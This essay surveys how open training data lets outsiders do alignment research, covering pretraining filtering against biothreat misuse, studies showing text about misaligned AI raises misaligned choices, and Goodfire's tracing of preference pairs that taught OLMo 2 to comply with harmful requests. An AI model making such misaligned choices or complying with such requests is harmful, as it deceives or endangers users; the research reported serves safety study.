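An auditor can often answer a question by reading a developer's records, but alignment researchers usually need to run experiments, which means changing the training data, retraining the model and comparing the results. Outsiders generally can't do this with the leading companies' models, only with a few smaller models whose builders publish everything.

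### Five kinds of data

| Kind of data | What researchers do with it | Leading closed models | Fully open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Trace a behaviour to its source, or test the effect of removing documents | Broad public summaries only | Full text |
| Preference and other post-training data | Find the examples that taught a bad habit | Private | Full, though models wrote much of it |
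| Intermediate versions of the model | See at which stage a behaviour appeared | Private | Free to download |
| Logs of real use | Test a model on requests that people actually make | Private | A few older public collections |
| Reasoning traces | Compare what a model writes while thinking with what it does | Mostly summaries | Full traces, with the examples that taught them |

Companies such as DeepSeek fall in between, since outsiders can examine the finished model but not its training data.

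*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) examines what researchers can conclude at each level of openness. One example is enough for an ordinary customer to prove that a closed model can do something. Explaining the behaviour is much harder, because the product combines a model with hidden instructions, filters and other software, and any of these could be responsible. The product also changes. Scores on a test of recognising prime numbers differed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models. OpenAI has since retired both versions of one of those models, GPT-3.5, so nobody can repeat the test on them. Downloadable weights solve these problems, but researchers may still need the training data to explain where a behaviour came from.

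Scarcity explains only some of the gaps in the table. Developers would keep intermediate versions of their models private even if data were plentiful, because each is a nearly finished product. Scarcity does give them a reason to withhold preference data and chat logs, since people made them and rivals would like to train on them. But chat logs also contain customers' secrets, so developers would have good reason to withhold them anyway.

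### Removing documents before training

Anyone who downloads a model can train it a little further and undo its refusals. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model is harder to misuse if it never reads about dangerous biology. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of public text, varying only what they filtered out.

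During pretraining, the filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a keyword list, about 8% of documents. For the last 50 billion tokens, one version also used a small classifier to keep documents that the keyword filter had flagged but that looked harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted this for more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training, and they did no worse on unrelated tests. But they could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt, and no defence the team tried withstood an attack that combined this with the extra training.

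O'Brien and colleagues released their models and data, which made the next experiment cheaper. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026, *Alignment Pretraining*) reused the unfiltered model to study whether writing about misbehaving AI teaches AI to misbehave. They trained one new version without most of the text about AI and two with extra synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the training data. AI systems behaved badly in one version's documents and well in the other's. The models then chose between an aligned and a misaligned action in a set of questions. The synthetic documents covered the situations in only some of these questions.

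| Version | Misaligned choices, situations in the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Part of the difference remained after the models had identical post-training. When the prompt told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained with documents about aligned AI chose the worse option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. A small model's answers to two-option questions may not predict how a powerful agent would act, but the experiment does show that pretraining text can affect such choices, which nobody could have shown by questioning a finished model.

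Each training run took about 20,000 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip. At $2.50 an hour, a price the research company Goodfire uses in its estimates, each run costs about $50,000. A university group could afford a few such runs if someone else has already collected the text.

### Tracing a weakened safeguard

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, explain how preference training, which rewards the kind of answer that people or other models favour, can teach something unintended. In theory, the trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to

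old probability × exp(*r*/*β*),

where *r* is the answer's reward and *β* sets how strongly training holds the model to its old behaviour. Let *β* = 0.5, and take two answers that start out equally likely. If one earns 1 more in reward, it becomes *e*² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the other.

The reward *r* combines everything the preferred answers have in common into a single number. Suppose the preferred answers are better written but also more willing to comply with harmful requests, and that compliance alone adds 0.5 to the reward. Training then makes a harmful answer *e* ≈ 2.7 times as likely as an equally well-written refusal. Someone has to look at the individual pairs of answers to notice this before training.

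Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes a real case in OLMo 2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Before preference training, the model refused requests such as one to spread false information about a competitor. Afterwards it often complied if the request came with a formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. Ai2 had published the model from just before and just after this stage, along with all 378,000 preference pairs, so Goodfire could look for the cause:

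1. It collected 150 harmful requests that the earlier version refused and the later one answered.
2. It recorded the earlier version's internal activity on each refusal and each harmful answer. The average difference between them gave a direction that represented the change.
3. It calculated the same kind of difference between the preferred and rejected answers in every training pair.
4. It ranked the pairs by how closely they matched the direction, removed the top 30,000 and repeated the preference training.

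Once Goodfire had found the direction, ranking all the pairs in the dataset cost about $30. Deleting the top-ranked pairs cut the harmful behaviour by 63%. Many of those pairs seemed to have the wrong answer marked as better, and swapping their labels instead cut the behaviour by 78%. Twenty other AI models had written the answers in the dataset, and leaving out the answers from the four worst models cut it by 84%.

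Bhalla and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, found that Dolci, the preference data for the newer Olmo 3, also made it easier to get harmful answers from a model. Their method flags such problems before training begins and finds behaviors that nobody would think to test for. Ai2 (2026) reports that preference training made Olmo more likely to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

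Another group got a similar result with a different test. *Where do LLM values come from* put 43,960 questions to Olmo 3 at each stage of its training and ranked the values its answers expressed. The model became safer during training on demonstrations, became less safe during preference training, and hardly changed during the final stage, which rewarded correct answers on checkable tasks.

Even with the training data, researchers can't always explain a model's behavior. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tried to remove several habits from a version of Olmo 3, including its use of bold type and its tendency to tell people that their feelings are valid. For each habit, they removed the 10% or 25% of demonstrations that seemed most responsible and retrained the model. This usually worked no better than removing demonstrations at random. Fewer than 0.2%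 of the documents paired the word "valid" with words like "feeling", yet removing 10% of the data did not make the model call people's feelings valid less often. When they deleted every bold marker from the training data, the model still used bold as often as before.

Refusing harmful requests was the exception, since removing the relevant examples did reduce it. That fits Goodfire's result on refusals. Rosser and Lee used only 1% of the demonstrations and a training method that needs little compute, so a full run might give different results. They suspect that the model had already learned most of the other habits as part of a general assistant character that almost any chat data will bring out. If they are right, an overseer who read every demonstration could still fail to predict how the model would behave.

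Searching the training data for text that matches a model's answers is easier than retraining the model, but it gives weaker evidence of what shaped those answers. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used Ai2's search tool to find training documents that shared phrases with OLMo 2's answers to moral questions. For answers in English, 96.4% of those documents came from pretraining. But pretraining uses far more text than the later stages, so most matches would come from it even if the later stages had shaped the answers more.

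### The fully open models and how far they lag

A model is fully open if its builders publish its weights, data and training code. The team behind DR Tulu, a research agent, released its own training data, but *Project Greenhouse* (2026) doesn't count the agent as fully open because the team started from someone else's model, whose pretraining data aren't fully available.

Three model families share the top score of 89 out of 100 on Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index*: Ai2's Olmo, the Swiss public consortium's Apertus, and K2-V2 from the Institute of Foundation Models. A model from Nvidia's Nemotron family scores 83 because Nvidia shares a substantial part of its data, but not all. The European Open Source AI Index (2026) also lists older or smaller families, including Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI. In November 2026 Ai2 added Olmicro, five very small models with versions saved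 throughout training, for studying how abilities develop.

These models are much weaker than the best commercial ones. Olmo 3.1 32B Think scores 13.9 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, according to LLMBase's *ai2 Models*. In April 2026 the leading closed model scored 60 and the best models with downloadable weights scored 54, according to Artificial Analysis's *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* also finds a small gap between these two groups. The gap is large mainly for models whose developers publish the data as well as the weights.

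Olmo 3.1 is still capable enough to be worth studying. It correctly answers 59% of a set of very hard science questions, compared with about 65% for experts with doctorates. But it scored zero on a difficult test of agents working in a software terminal.

Much of the gap is financial. Bill Hilf, who chairs Ai2's board, said in March 2026 that it is "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". GeekWire's *Microsoft adds more former Ai2 researchers to its Superintelligence team* reports that at least ten of Ai2's people, including the core of the Olmo team, have since moved to Microsoft. Ai2 does have a $152 million award from the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia, and its *Open by design* (2026) says the first computers the award paid for are now running.

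Data scarcity could widen the gap between fully open models and the leading closed ones. An open project can train only on data that it may also republish, while a closed developer can license a newspaper archive or a hospital's scans for training without being allowed to pass them on. As more of the useful data comes under such licences, fully open models will have to do without it, and alignment researchers will be experimenting on models that resemble the leading ones less and less. This would happen even if developers became no more secretive than they are now.

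### Whether results from small models carry over

One view is that this matters little, because findings from small models apply to large ones and developers' own staff can do any work that needs private data. Some evidence supports the first claim. The weakness that Goodfire found in the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 was even stronger in the 32-billion-weight version, and a related weakness appeared in the next generation. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025), which tests how much of its training data a model will repeat, uses OLMo 2 partly because the model performs well enough that the findings are likely to apply to other models. Confirming that expectation would require the closed developers' data.

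Developers' staff have also done useful work of this kind. *Where do LLM values come from* cites a case in which Anthropic found that certain datasets had made Claude hallucinate details from fictional scenarios about misaligned AI. Anthropic fixed the problem through training. Tice and colleagues later used public data to show that writing about AI can shape a model's choices, so research inside and outside developers can reach similar conclusions.

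Critics reply that open models lack the abilities needed for the behaviour people fear most. A model that can't finish a hard task in a terminal can't secretly sabotage one. Tice and colleagues deliberately wrote questions that a weak model could answer, so they measured which choice it would pick, not whether it could carry out a plan. METR judged Anthropic's models low-risk mainly because their abilities were limited, which also implies that the danger will come from stronger models.

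Results can also fail to carry over between models of similar size. Researchers often test their detection tools on "model organisms", which are models trained to have a known quirk. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) finds that success depends strongly on how the model was trained to have the quirk. Generating the training data for one quirk in a different way made it consistently harder to detect, and also changed the ranking of training methods from easiest to hardest to detect. A tool that works on an open model may therefore miss the same trait in a commercial one, whose training data nobody outside the company has seen.

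Internal findings are hard to check as well. An outsider who reads that a company traced a fault to a dataset can't repeat the experiment or see which other explanations the company tried.

Neither side has the evidence to settle this. Methods probably carry over better than particular findings. A developer could already run Goodfire's ranking on its own preference data, whatever habits models learn from that data. Outsiders would learn the result only if the developer published it.

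### Preference data and chat logs that researchers still use

Developers and universities once released more of this material. In 2022 Anthropic published a large set of human judgements about which of two answers was more helpful or less harmful. A year later academics released LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of one million conversations between members of the public and various chatbots. Ai2 and others followed with WildChat, a set of conversations that people shared in return for free use of ChatGPT.

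Research from 2026 still relies on these collections. Goodfire drew its test requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M, and *Where do LLM values come from* used both WildChat and Anthropic's judgements. The collections are useful, but they contain few of the situations that worry researchers now, because people chatting with bots in 2023 were not handing a day's work to agents.

Some developers still release post-training data, but the human preference data behind the leading models stays private. Recent releases include Dolci and several Nvidia datasets (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Models wrote a large share of such data, so it is good for studying what training does to a model but is a poor record of what people want. OpenAI has published HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with marking criteria written by doctors. These criteria record expert judgement, but they are meant for testing models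 and don't show which judgements OpenAI trained on.

Universities, as well as developers, could publish new logs. WildChat gave people free access to a chatbot in exchange for permission to publish their conversations. A university could make the same offer with today's agents, though the free access would cost much more and few companies would let their staff take part.

### What researcher-access programmes offer

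Most leading developers' programmes give outsiders money, computing power or access to models. Training data are not among the advertised benefits.

- **Credits.** OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program* gives credits that expire after a year and work only on publicly available models. Anthropic's equivalent usually provides $1,000, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025).
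- **Early access.** Under OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024), safety researchers could apply to try unreleased models, for safety research only. OpenAI could review what they typed and withdraw access.
- **Fellowships.** Anthropic pays fellows $3,850 a week for four months, with mentoring and about $15,000 a month of computing, Almeida (2026) reports in *Anthropic Opens AI Safety Fellows Program With $15K Monthly Compute*. OpenAI's first fellowship runs from September 2026 to February 2027 and offers a stipend, model access and technical support, according to Waters (2026), in *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research*.

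At $2.50 an hour, a fellow's computing budget would buy about 24,000 hours of H100 time. With open data, that is enough for one run of the kind that Tice and colleagues did, but no budget would let the fellow experiment on a closed model's pretraining.

A few people get much more access. By July 2025, Anthropic had given Ryan Greenblatt, of the non-profit Redwood Research, employee-level access. Such arrangements depend on the company trusting one person, and other scientists can't use them to replicate the work.

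The programmes differ on publication. Anthropic expects its fellows to produce publishable work, while OpenAI refers applicants for credits to a separate policy on sharing results. Rules about use may be a bigger obstacle. People who test whether a model will help with a crime can look like people who want the help, and OpenAI's usage policies apply to researchers with credits too. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* warns that researchers acting in good faith risk losing their accounts. That risk gives researchers who need their accounts for future papers a reason to avoid questions that might get them banned.

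Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommended legal protection for such work, stable versions of models, and controlled access to models and data through an independent intermediary. Access through an intermediary would help most with the experiments described here. The intermediary could let a researcher submit a model behaviour, have the developer's computers rank the training examples that contributed to it, and release the main patterns in the ranking but not the examples.

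### The price of expert judgement

Safety researchers also buy human data. They pay biologists to say which facts are dangerous, security specialists to rate code, and clinicians to judge advice to someone in distress. Developers hire many of the same people to make their models more capable, through companies such as Mercor, whose revenue has grown very quickly. Safety teams probably pay more because of this competition, but Mercor's revenue could also have grown because it hired more experts at the same rate. No public figures separate higher pay from more hiring.

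What experts charge could decide whether a small group can run a study. If three experts each reviewed 1,000 model answers at ten minutes per answer, the work would take 500 hours. At $100 an hour, that would cost $50,000, as much as pretraining one of Tice and colleagues' models. If competition from developers doubled the rate, a group with a fixed budget would have to halve the number of answers.

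Publishing experts' work softens the effect, because other researchers can reuse it. O'Brien and colleagues built their keyword list from 24,453 documents that an earlier project had collected. Their main test of biological knowledge, which specialists had written, came from the same project. Researchers have also softened the effect by handing much of the judging to AI. Goodfire used one of OpenAI's small models to score answers for harm, and estimated that having it rate every pair in the OLMo 2 preference data cost $500, the price of five hours with the expert mentioned above.

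Cheap AI judges have drawbacks. In Goodfire's comparison, the examples an AI judge picked were less useful for fixing the model than those found from the model's internal activity. The judge is also usually a closed product, so its owner can change or retire it, and later researchers may be unable to repeat the scoring. Some experts are still needed to check whether the judge is right, and their judgements are most exposed to rising prices in fields such as dangerous biology, where few people are qualified.
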